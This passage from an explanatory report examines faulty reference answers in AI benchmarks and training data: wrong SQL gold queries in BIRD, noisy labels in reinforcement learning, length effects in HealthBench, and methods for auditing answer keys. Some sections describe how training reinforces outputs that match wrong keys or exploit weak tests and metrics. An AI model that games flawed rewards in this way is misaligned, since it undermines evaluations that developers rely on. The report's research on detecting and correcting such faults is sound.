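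A nonresponsive reference is a different problem, and neither Krumdick and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested partial or evasive ones. The closest test is Krumdick and colleagues' use of unrelated references, which did little harm. But a judge can easily dismiss an answer to another question, whereas the shop assistant's reply, "You can return the kettle to any of our shops", is on the right subject and looks like an answer.

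Under the rules in the SimpleQA prompt, a response is correct if it contains the key's important information and doesn't contradict it. If the response lacks that information but doesn't contradict the key, it counts as "not attempted". If the shop assistant's reply were the key, a judge following these rules would mark "any of our shops" correct and both "thirty days" and "ninety days" not attempted, although "thirty days" is the right answer.

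A partial key could instead make the judge too lenient. If the key were "More than two weeks", then "thirty days" and "ninety days" would both agree with it, and a judge could reasonably pass both. An auditor who looked only for true answers marked wrong would miss this fault.

### Checklists drawn from a reference

Some judges work from a checklist, or rubric, instead of comparing the response with the reference as a whole. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark on companies' filings with the US financial regulator, the judge receives a list of key points along with the reference answer. It labels each point as present, partial, missing or incorrect in the response, then gives an overall grade.

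The grading rules handle nonresponsive answers well. A response is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference, a "failure" if it is irrelevant, generic or empty, and "partial" if it is relevant but covers only some of the essential points. The rules also forbid the judge from marking a response incorrect just for leaving out a key point if it contains other correct information.

These rules still depend on the key points being the right ones. A list drawn from the shop assistant's reply would have only one point, that any shop accepts returns. The answer "Thirty days" would miss that point, yet it would not fit the description of a partial, incorrect or failed response. The answer "Any of our shops" would cover the whole list, but a careful judge might still fail it because it doesn't address what the customer wanted to know. Unlike the SimpleQA prompt, the rules at least give the judge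 a basis for noticing the problem.

A reference that does answer the question can also produce a poor checklist. In ELI5, 42% of the sentences in valid answers do not directly answer the question. If a developer made every sentence an equally weighted key point, a response could earn two-fifths of the marks without answering the question. Someone who wrote the checklist from the question rather than the reference, as physicians do for some medical tests, would be more likely to start with the number of days.

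## Wrong gold queries in a database benchmark and training on answer keys

Some AI judges override an answer key that seems wrong. A program that only compares results can't, so it passes every error in the key on to the score or the reward. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, uses such a program. Each item has a database, a question, often a hint about the subject, and a gold query, the reference answer a person wrote in the database language SQL. The program runs the gold query and the model's query, and marks the model correct if the results match.

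### A query that answers a different question

One BIRD item asks how many male users have posted a tweet with over 1,000 likes. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, print its gold query. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
SELECT COUNT(TweetID)
FROM twitter JOIN user ON twitter.UserID = user.UserID
WHERE Likes > 10 AND Gender = 'Male'
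```

The query runs without an error, but it counts tweets with more than 10 likes that were posted by men. Suppose the database contains two men, one who posted two tweets with 1,500 likes each and one who posted a single tweet with 40 likes. The correct answer is 1, but the gold query returns 3.

This reference query is nonresponsive because it correctly answers a question that the item doesn't ask. But the grading program uses only the query's result, 3, which is a wrong answer to the item's question. Checking that the query runs would not reveal the fault. The corrected version raises the threshold to 1,000 and uses the SQL keyword DISTINCT to count each man once, however many popular tweets he has.

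### Error rates in BIRD

BIRD's makers had annotators work double-blind and experts review the results, but many errors got through. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Riseby and colleagues, 2024) reports faults in 49% of all 106 finance items in the part of BIRD that researchers use for testing, and wrong gold queries in 21%. One query matched clients to bank accounts by district, so it linked people to accounts that belonged to others in their district.

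*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) is a later audit that covered more subjects. Jin and Zhu used an AI reviewer to flag suspect items in Mini-Dev, a selection of 498 test items. Experts then checked the flagged items, searched for similar errors elsewhere, and found faults in 263 items (52.8%). In 58% of the faulty items, the annotator had misunderstood the data, for example by overlooking that one event could have several budget entries. Others had ambiguous questions or wrong hints. One hint equated grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten.

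The training items are no better. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) sampled 600 of them at random. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them. They found that 372 items (62%) needed a change. Zhu and Choi found nearly the same rate in a larger sample.

| Audit | Items checked | Items with any fault | Faulty gold queries |
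|---|---|---|---|
| Wretblad and colleagues | 106 finance test items | 49% | 21% |
| Jin and Zhu | 498 test items (Mini-Dev) | 53% | not given |
| Jin and Zhu | 100 random test items | 48% | 41% |
| Zhu and Kang | 600 training items | 62% | not given |
| Zhu and Choi | about 2,500 training items | 61% | 52% |

The last column matters most for grading, and its figures depend on how strict the auditor is. Zhu and Choi corrected queries that returned only one of several tied winners, though some people would accept those queries. Each corrected query had to return a different result from the original, but auditors also changed some gold queries to fit a reworded question. One corrected version of Mini-Dev keeps the original questions and hints and changes only 16% of the gold queries. The share of wrong keys could therefore be from about one in six to one in two. Even the lower figure is within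 the range estimated for Humanity's Last Exam.

### Effects on rankings

Jin and Zhu ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of their 100 random items. A system called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. The systems moved five places on average, and some moved nine.

With only 100 items, a few answers can change a system's rank, so exactly how far each system moved is uncertain. But the systems' ranking on these items before correction was close to their ranking on the full test set (a rank correlation of 0.85) and only weakly related to their ranking after correction (0.32). Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the change in ranking.

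Some of CHESS's new points came from items where it had used DISTINCT and the annotators had forgotten to. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had left out DISTINCT on two items, as the annotators had. It lost credit for both when the answer key was corrected, and its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

### Training on the original and corrected items

Zhu and Kang used their 600 items to measure how the errors affect training. They trained each of five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, twice by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), once on the original items and once on the corrected ones. A query earned a reward of 1 if its result matched the gold query's. They tested the models on a version of Mini-Dev that the company Arcwise had corrected independently.

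Models trained on the original items had accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected items. The corrections also covered questions and hints, so the difference can't be attributed to the gold queries alone. The corrected training and test items may also share conventions, such as how to handle duplicates, which would favor the models trained on corrected data.

The benefit carried over to a different benchmark, so shared conventions can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and Choi trained one of the same models, Qwen3-235B, on their larger corrected set. On two versions of Spider 2, a harder set of database questions, it scored about 12 and 14 points higher than when trained on BIRD's original training data.

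Training on the original data can be worse than no training. In Zhu and Choi's tests on two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, it lowered the accuracy of another model, Kimi-K2.6, by 7.0 and 5.0 points. Training on the corrected data raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.0 points, though the original set was 3.8 times as large. On 30 problems that require DISTINCT, a model trained on uncorrected data used it properly in only 5, evidently because it had learned the annotators' habit of leaving it out.

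### How the policy learns from a wrong key

Zhu and Kang used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR. It turns the rewards for a group of responses to one question into advantages, which measure how each reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The size of the advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability.

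Suppose a gold query wrongly leaves out DISTINCT, and the policy writes eight queries. Seven correctly include the keyword, and one leaves it out. Only that one matches the key, so the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The mistaken query gets an advantage of +2.65, and each correct one gets −0.38.

If a share p of the group matches the key, each match gets √((1 − p)/p) and each non-match gets −√(p/(1 − p)). Here are the values for a group of eight.

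| Responses that match the wrong key | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A response gets the largest positive advantage when it is the only one that matches the key, so the method most strongly reinforces a rare mistake that happens to match. When seven responses match, the policy already makes the annotator's mistake most of the time, and training strongly penalizes the one correct response.

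As with the kettle question, the policy learns nothing from a wrong key if none of its responses match it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore calls a wrong label active if the policy can match it and inactive otherwise. The key for the question about tweets is probably inactive, because a model would hardly ever write 10 when the question says 1,000. Keys that leave out DISTINCT are more likely to be active, because a model could easily make the same mistake.

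Repeated attempts make a match more likely. Zhu and Kang's models wrote 16 responses to each question and went through the data ten times, for a total of 160 attempts per question. If a policy makes the matching mistake in 1% of its attempts, the chance of at least one match is 15% in one group of 16 and 80% over all 160 attempts.

### The dispute over wrong labels in mathematics

Earlier papers had suggested that wrong labels barely harm RLVR. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. According to Zhu and Kang, the same project found gains of up to 24 points with answer keys consisting entirely of the model's own wrong answers.

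In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

The gains from random rewards may be smaller than they look. *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, notes a complaint that the untrained model's score should have been 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If so, random rewards added only 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

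The choice of model also matters, since Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Gupta and Joshi also describe evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed 55% of them, while Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed only 4%. *Spurious Rewards* instead attributes the gains to a limit on the size of each training step, which amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right.

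Zhu and Kang obtained the project's supposedly wrong labels, checked 20 by hand, and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognize a correct answer written in a different form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769. The gap between 8 in 20 and 16.4% is hard to explain by chance, so some correct labels may remain. If so, training on purely wrong labels would probably do even more harm than the study found.

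After the cleaning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the wrong labels than when trained on correct ones. The gap was 8.5 to 10 points on two sets of competition problems. Replacing 10% of the correct labels with wrong ones lowered the average score on five tests by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

Part of the earlier finding still holds. Even with every label wrong, training improved the model's results when it had one attempt per problem. But it did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, so it had probably learned the format and little mathematics. With several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than it had before training.

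Zhu and Kang also replaced the answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, which left the model well below its starting accuracy. The model would rarely match such a label, but each match, effectively a lucky guess, would earn a large advantage. That could explain why random labels did more damage than random rewards, which favor no particular answer.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models were more tolerant of wrong labels. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, and saw little loss with up to 30% of the labels wrong. In mathematics and science, Qwen models held up until about 70% of the labels were wrong, while a Llama model got worse once 50% were wrong. The Llama model earned nearly the same reward in training however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was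 memorizing them.

The two studies' results differ less at low error rates than their conclusions do. Zhu and Kang say there is no safe level of error, but a loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate could easily look like little or no loss in another experiment. The results do differ at higher rates, possibly because the studies used different models and problems. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model could sometimes solve before training, so training with correct labels always had some correct answers to reinforce.

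### Random errors and learnable errors

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of error. A checker makes a false positive when it rewards an incorrect response, and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. If these errors are random, a correct response earns an average reward of 1 − false-negative rate, and an incorrect one earns an average equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

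J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

Perfect rewards give J = 1. If a checker reverses 40% of its verdicts at random, J is 0.2, so the signal is a fifth as strong but still favors correct answers. When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which flipped preference labels shrink a majority's margin.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their model, when J is positive, the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy as it would with perfect rewards, only more slowly. When J is zero the policy learns nothing, and when J is negative it gets worse. In their experiments with programming tasks, training also switched from improving the policy to worsening it at zero. The result fits Lv and colleagues' experiments, in which a Qwen model learned with 40% of the rewards reversed but failed to learn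 with 50%.

Real training doesn't always recover so well. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, though J was still 0.4. A fixed training budget, or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, can also turn a delay into a permanent loss. The two kinds of error can have different effects even when J is the same. In one of Rad and colleagues' tests with J at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with perfect rewards.

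A wrong answer key doesn't fit the random model, because its errors all fall on the same questions. On a question with a wrong key, every correct response fails, so the false-negative rate is 1 and J equals minus the false-positive rate. If the policy can match the key, it therefore learns to give the wrong answer to that question, even if J is well above zero across the whole dataset.

That lesson spreads further if the wrong keys have something in common. When Lv and colleagues reversed a question's rewards, every wrong answer to it earned the same reward, and wrong answers to different questions presumably had little in common. The policy could learn mostly from the 60% of questions with correct rewards. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from the model itself, so they reinforced mistakes it already tended to make. BIRD's missing DISTINCTs are similar, since the same omission earns a reward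 on many questions.

The most lasting harm comes from false positives that a policy can learn to produce consistently. In controlled arithmetic experiments, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that such errors can halt or reverse learning even if they are rare at first. Gupta and Joshi place Zhu and Kang's wrong labels between these errors and random ones, because the wrong labels reduced accuracy steadily as their share grew but didn't cause a sudden collapse.

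This explains the contrast between Lv and colleagues' results and Zhu and Kang's. It doesn't fully explain Rahman and colleagues' results, because their wrong labels also came from the model's own mistakes. What a model learned before RLVR seems to matter as well. Rahman and colleagues found that a Llama model performed much better with wrong labels after further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning.

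### Faulty references and tests in other data

Wrong references are also common in other code and mathematics data. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgments of steps in mathematical solutions.

When tests replace an answer key, weak tests accept some incorrect programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families with weak tests. As the theory predicts for a positive J, the share of incorrect programs that passed didn't grow in any family. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a limited set of tasks, which an average over all tasks would hide.

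A wrong database query can also earn a reward if it returns the same result as the gold query on the test database. One query in Zhu and Choi's study should have averaged a customer's order totals, but it averaged the prices of individual items. It still earned a reward because each of that customer's orders contained only one item. Zhu and Choi used a program that looks for databases on which two queries give different results, and estimated that 32.8% of the rewarded queries were not equivalent to the gold query. These errors can occur even when the gold query is correct, because they come from testing on a single database.

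### Correcting the algorithm or the data

Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO on mathematics data with half the labels wrong. Some were meant to make training more stable, and one corrects for a known error rate. None consistently did better than ordinary GRPO, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. The correction failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rate, because it assumes that errors are random and can't identify which questions have wrong keys. The correction didn't reliably help on BIRD either, and it made one model significantly worse there.

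Improving the reward helped more in Zhu and Choi's study, but less than correcting the data. They reduced the reward for queries that the equivalence program rejected, and penalized the model for not checking its work against the hints. Together these changes added 2.8 and 3.8 points on the two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, on top of the 7.2 and 5.0 points from corrected data. When they trained on the original data with the same reward changes, the model still ended up less accurate than before training.

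## Professionals' answers that models now match or outscore

Even when a qualified person writes a careful, correct reference answer, a model can write a better one. Freelance writers who summarized news articles in 2023 only matched a language model. On several medical tests, models now score higher than doctors, though part of their lead depends on how the tests award points.

### Doctors' replies in HealthBench

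OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, in May 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For each conversation, HealthBench stores a list of criteria that the doctors wrote for judging any reply, instead of one good reply. Liu and Liu's *Dissecting HealthBench* (2025) counts 48,562 criteria in total, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 per conversation.

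Each criterion carries points, which are negative if it describes something harmful. An AI judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and a program then computes

score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

In one HealthBench conversation, someone has found an older neighbor unresponsive on the ground. Digital Health Insights' *OpenAI creates HealthBench, a tool to evaluate healthcare AI chat models* (2025) reports a score of 77% for a reply that opened with clear advice to call emergency services and explained what to tell them. Suppose the scoring list gave 10 points for calling for help, 8 for checking the neighbor's breathing, 4 for what to tell the dispatcher and 3 for staying at the scene. A reply of only "Call an ambulance now" would then earn 10 of the 25 points, or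 40%, although it gives the most important advice and directly answers the question.

OpenAI also had doctors write replies, some unaided and some by editing a model's reply. The unaided doctors scored lower than the September 2024 models, and editing raised those models' scores. By April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the unaided doctors, and editing no longer improved the models' replies. liminalmd also reports the April 2025 results in *HealthBench from OpenAI*.

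The editing result is harder to dismiss than the unaided one, because unaided doctors can lose points just by being brief, while doctors who edit start with a reply as long as the model's and only have to fix its errors and gaps. By 2025 the doctors either found little to fix or made changes that the criteria didn't reward.

OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally answer medical questions in chat messages. Its best model, o3, was also far from perfect, scoring 0.60.

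### How much of the gap is length

Doctors tend to write short answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500, which gives them more chances to meet a grading criterion.

To measure this effect, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the resulting corrections, in points out of 100. They leave the score of a 2,000-character reply unchanged, lower the scores of longer replies, and raise those of shorter ones.

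| Version of HealthBench | Correction per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.99 |
| Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 3.92 |
| Consensus (only highly validated criteria) | 0.20 |
| Professional (clinicians' own tasks, 2026) | 1.47 |

A 94-word answer has about 600 characters, so the correction would add roughly 8 points to its score on the original version. That is probably too little, because the first few sentences of a reply usually earn the most points, and OpenAI fitted a straight line to models that write much longer answers.

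Correcting scores for length can change a ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose replies on the Hard version averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After the correction, the medical model scored 25.25 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.21. Reversing the correction gives raw scores of about 42 for the medical model and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the medical model ahead.

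However, judges don't seem to reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher (correlations of 0.60 to 0.74) because they covered more criteria. One group of writers averaged about 230 characters and another about 520, yet their mean scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, similarly found that their system's replies of under 2,000 characters scored worst on HealthBench Professional because they had dropped content.

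Doctors' low scores therefore seem to reflect missing content more than a bias towards long text. It is less clear whether patients need that content. On the Consensus version, longer answers score almost no higher, which might mean that the extra text mostly meets criteria that only some doctors would insist on. But models already score about 95 on that version, so they have little room to improve.

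### Doctors with unlimited time

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, with 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI matched each task to a doctor in a suitable specialty, who had internet access and no time limit but could not use AI. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) reports scores by type of task, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the overall scores.

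| Tasks | Doctors | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All 525 tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

The scores include the length correction, so long replies are unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-5.4 itself was only 4.4 points ahead of the doctors. Most of the larger lead comes from the clinicians' product, especially in writing and documentation. The Decoder considers it unclear how much of that reflects the clinical setup and how much reflects the way OpenAI built the benchmark. On difficult tasks from clinicians' ordinary work, the product and the doctors were statistically tied.

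OpenAI deliberately included more of the conversations that were hard for its own models. This should have lowered the models' scores more than the doctors', much as the difficulty filter did in Humanity's Last Exam.

Newer models have a clearer lead. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives corrected scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.76 for Claude Opus 5. Comparisons between studies are rough, because scores vary with the judge and with how much of the conversation the system receives. Cruz and Rey-Blanco's system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 22% of the tasks, the user sends a follow-up, such as a request for a table of permitted foods. The standard program passes on only that last message, and an earlier version of their system gained 5 points when it received the whole conversation.

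OpenAI also ran a test without criteria lists. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those written by doctors with unlimited time. The panel found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context. OpenAI was testing its own product and does not say whether the panel knew which replies came from a model.

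### Volunteers as a standard

In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared doctors' replies on a Reddit forum with a chatbot's, and raters judged the chatbot's to be better and more empathetic. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got the same result. It also found that the doctors' replies seemed more hurried.

These doctors were volunteers answering strangers in their spare time, so their replies are arguably a poor guide to what a doctor can do. Researchers still use such replies as a baseline. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Reddit doctors unfavorably at least 45% of the time in nine of ten areas, and rated Gemini 2.5 Pro favorably over 90% of the time in nine.

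Doctors did better outside Reddit, in a setting closer to their normal work. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports that they outperformed ChatGPT in real counseling about medicines, with a median reply of 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. But in *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than an expert group for accuracy and completeness. That study used general patient questions that its researchers expected chatbots to answer correctly.

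### Finished work in 44 occupations

For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,320 tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks took an average of seven hours, and each came with the professional's finished work, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared this work with models' versions without being told which was which. Comparisons took over an hour on average.

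Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original tests, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work. Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025, so graders preferred the professional's version only 29.1% of the time. In OpenAI's later update, the top model reached roughly 74%.

Patwardhan and colleagues explain why models lost in more detail than why professionals lost. Most of the models they analyzed lost mainly because they didn't follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, and GPT-5 on accuracy, which may explain why professionals lost to each.

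Appearance may have influenced the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude's success rate was 14% on plain text but 48% on PowerPoint files. These rates aren't directly comparable, because plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than PowerPoint tasks.

Individual verdicts are also uncertain, since human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work better than the professional's about 23% of the time and bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Their most common rating was usable but weaker than the professional's.

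### When a better answer scores lower

A score based on closeness to a reference goes up as a model approaches the reference's quality, but it can fall once the model does better. Suppose a full answer to a medical question contains ten useful points, and the doctor's reference contains four of them. A metric compares points instead of words, using the same formula as ROUGE-L with equal weights:

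score = 2 × points in common / (points in the reference + points in the response)

| Useful points in the response | Points in common with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.57 |

The complete answer scores lower than one with only two useful points. If this score were a training reward, the policy would learn to leave out six useful points. Scoring only recall would prevent this drop, but the last three responses would then tie. A better response that corrected one of the doctor's points would also have lower recall.

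An AI judge can make the same mistake by treating anything that isn't in the reference as a fault. *HealMed* (2026) reduces this risk by telling graders to use an expert-verified reference only as guidance. A reply can get full marks for completeness without every detail in the reference if it includes all the essential information. This works only if the grader can tell what is essential, but AI judges rely most on a reference when they can't answer the question correctly themselves.

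Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, argue that treating expert opinion as the truth makes it hard to recognize work that is better than any expert's. They want researchers to test medical AI against what happened to real patients after treatment. That would help settle which treatment works, but not whether a reply explains it clearly.

### Criteria lists

A model can outscore the people who wrote a criteria list, because listing eleven requirements is easier than meeting them all in one reply. But the score is now limited by what the list covers, since a useful point that nobody listed earns no credit.

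*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no reasons for its criteria or their weights, and for not linking them to medical evidence. *Mindbench.ai* objects that few of the cases concern mental health and that clinicians from other fields scored most of those. Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at Mount Sinai's medical school, told STAT News that using an AI judge "may hide errors shared by both model and grader", according to OrthoAtlanta's *OpenAI Releases HealthBench Dataset to Test AI in Health Care*.

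Some criteria may also be wrong. Kaul and Khurshid report that 28 (2.5%) of 1,135 criteria from HealthBench Professional contradict clinical guidelines and 67 (5.9%) do not appear in them. If contradictions were spread at random at that rate, a conversation with 11 criteria would have a 24% chance of containing at least one. Guidelines can be out of date, so a contradiction doesn't prove that the criterion is wrong, but a model that followed the guideline would lose points.

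The tasks in HealthBench Professional came from doctors who were using ChatGPT, and the same doctors wrote the first version of the criteria. ChatGPT's replies may have influenced what the doctors thought to ask for, which would favor models that write like ChatGPT, though nobody seems to have tested this.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each criterion to a source and has independent experts settle disagreements. These checks should catch unsupported criteria more easily than missing ones. *WHBench* includes a criterion for whether a reply answers the question, so a reply that covers the right topics without answering it loses marks.

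### Blind comparison

A grader who compares two pieces of work can credit a good point that nobody anticipated. But if both leave out the same thing, the comparison won't reveal it, and a grader with the same training as the professional may not notice the omission.

Evaluators can sometimes tell who wrote an answer even when the names are hidden. Evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognized ChatGPT's replies at least 98.6% of the time. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes named itself. Beliefs about authorship affect ratings. Participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* found replies more empathetic when they thought a doctor had written them, and gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies that they believed were a doctor's.

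A human baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Suppose one model beats professionals 90% of the time and another beats them 95% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the second model would beat the first 68% of the time. If a weaker model beat professionals 50% of the time, a model better than it by the same margin would beat them 68% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis already ranks models on GDPval tasks by Elo rating, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reports an expected win rate of over 85% for that model against Sonnet 4.5. This win rate measures progress between versions, but an employer can't tell from it whether either model's work is good enough to use.

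## How to audit a set of reference answers

An audit should estimate how many reference answers are faulty and find as many of them as possible. Auditors can make the estimate from a random sample, but they also need a way to search the rest of the dataset for faulty answers.

Suppose the shop from the kettle example has 2,000 customer questions, each with a reply typed by an assistant, and wants to use them to test a chatbot. The shop's figures are invented, but the other audits described here are real.

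### Write a codebook

A codebook is a list of labels with rules for choosing between them. Here is one for the shop, with examples for the question "How many days do I have to return the kettle?"

| Label | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply gives what the customer asked for, and it is true | "Thirty days" |
| Wrong | The reply answers the question, but the answer is false | "Ninety days" |
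| Nonresponsive | The reply gives none of what the customer asked for | "You can return the kettle to any of our shops" |
| Partial | The reply gives only some of it | "More than two weeks" |
| Ambiguous question | The question has several reasonable readings with different answers | Online orders have a longer limit, and the customer doesn't mention where they bought the kettle |
| Unverifiable | The auditor can't find out whether the reply is true | The reply relies on a special offer of which the shop has no record |

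Annotators should judge the question first, then whether the reply answers it, and then whether the reply is true. If they check the facts first, they may pass "any of our shops" because it is true. The codebook should also include a rule to accept a reply that corrects a false presupposition, since Xu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about those in ELI5.

An annotator can test a reference by checking whether any correct answer could match it. The annotator writes a correct answer from the shop's policy before seeing the assistant's reply, then grades it by the same rule used for the chatbot. If the correct answer is "Thirty days" and the reference is "any of our shops", the reference would penalize every correct answer. The annotator should also try a false answer, since a partial reference such as "More than two weeks" could let a false answer pass.

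*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) used a shorter codebook to audit VersionQA, a set of 1,416 questions about successive versions of software documents and British laws. An AI model wrote the reference answers, but the same method works for human ones. The labels were correct, wrong, ambiguous and unverifiable. "Ambiguous" covered both partly correct answers and questions with several defensible answers. Separate labels are better, because a partly correct answer needs to be completed, while an ambiguous question needs to be reworded.

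The codebook is worth testing on a few dozen items first. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model audit the reference replies in a benchmark built from people's conversations with an AI companion. Their first instructions contained mistakes, including a wrong description of the right kind of reply to a message that opens a conversation. The model reported major problems in 952 of 1,533 items with those instructions and in 633 of 1,530 with corrected ones.

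### Draw a random sample and label it twice

The sample has to be a random one from the whole dataset. If a manager picks replies that look typical, or takes the first 200 in the file, nobody can tell how far the result applies to the rest.

The annotators should not see who or what wrote each reply, because beliefs about authorship affect ratings. They also need to know the subject. For the shop, two people who know its returns policy should label the replies separately and note which paragraph of the policy supports each label. They can then settle most disagreements by checking those paragraphs.

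Stuhlmann and colleagues drew 120 items, ten from each of six question types in each of two fields, software and law. Their annotators used a tool that listed a document's versions in order and showed the differences between them. The annotators recorded the evidence for every label and couldn't see each other's labels.

Only 40 of the items got labels from both annotators, and these were chosen because they depend on the order of versions. The annotators split the other 80 between them, and the second reviewed the first's work only on items given a label other than "correct". If one annotator missed a fault in those 80, probably nobody caught it.

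The annotators agreed on 39 of the 40 shared items, yet Cohen's kappa was only 0.79. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is very high when nearly every item is correct (about 88% here). Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.97. An audit of a mostly sound dataset should therefore report the plain percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

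### Report the rate with an interval

Suppose the shop's annotators check 200 replies. They label 170 correct, 12 nonresponsive, 4 partial, 4 wrong and 4 unverifiable, and mark the other 6 as having ambiguous questions. The nonresponsive, partial and wrong replies are faulty, so the fault rate is 20 in 200, or 10%. It would be 12% if all the unverifiable replies were faulty too.

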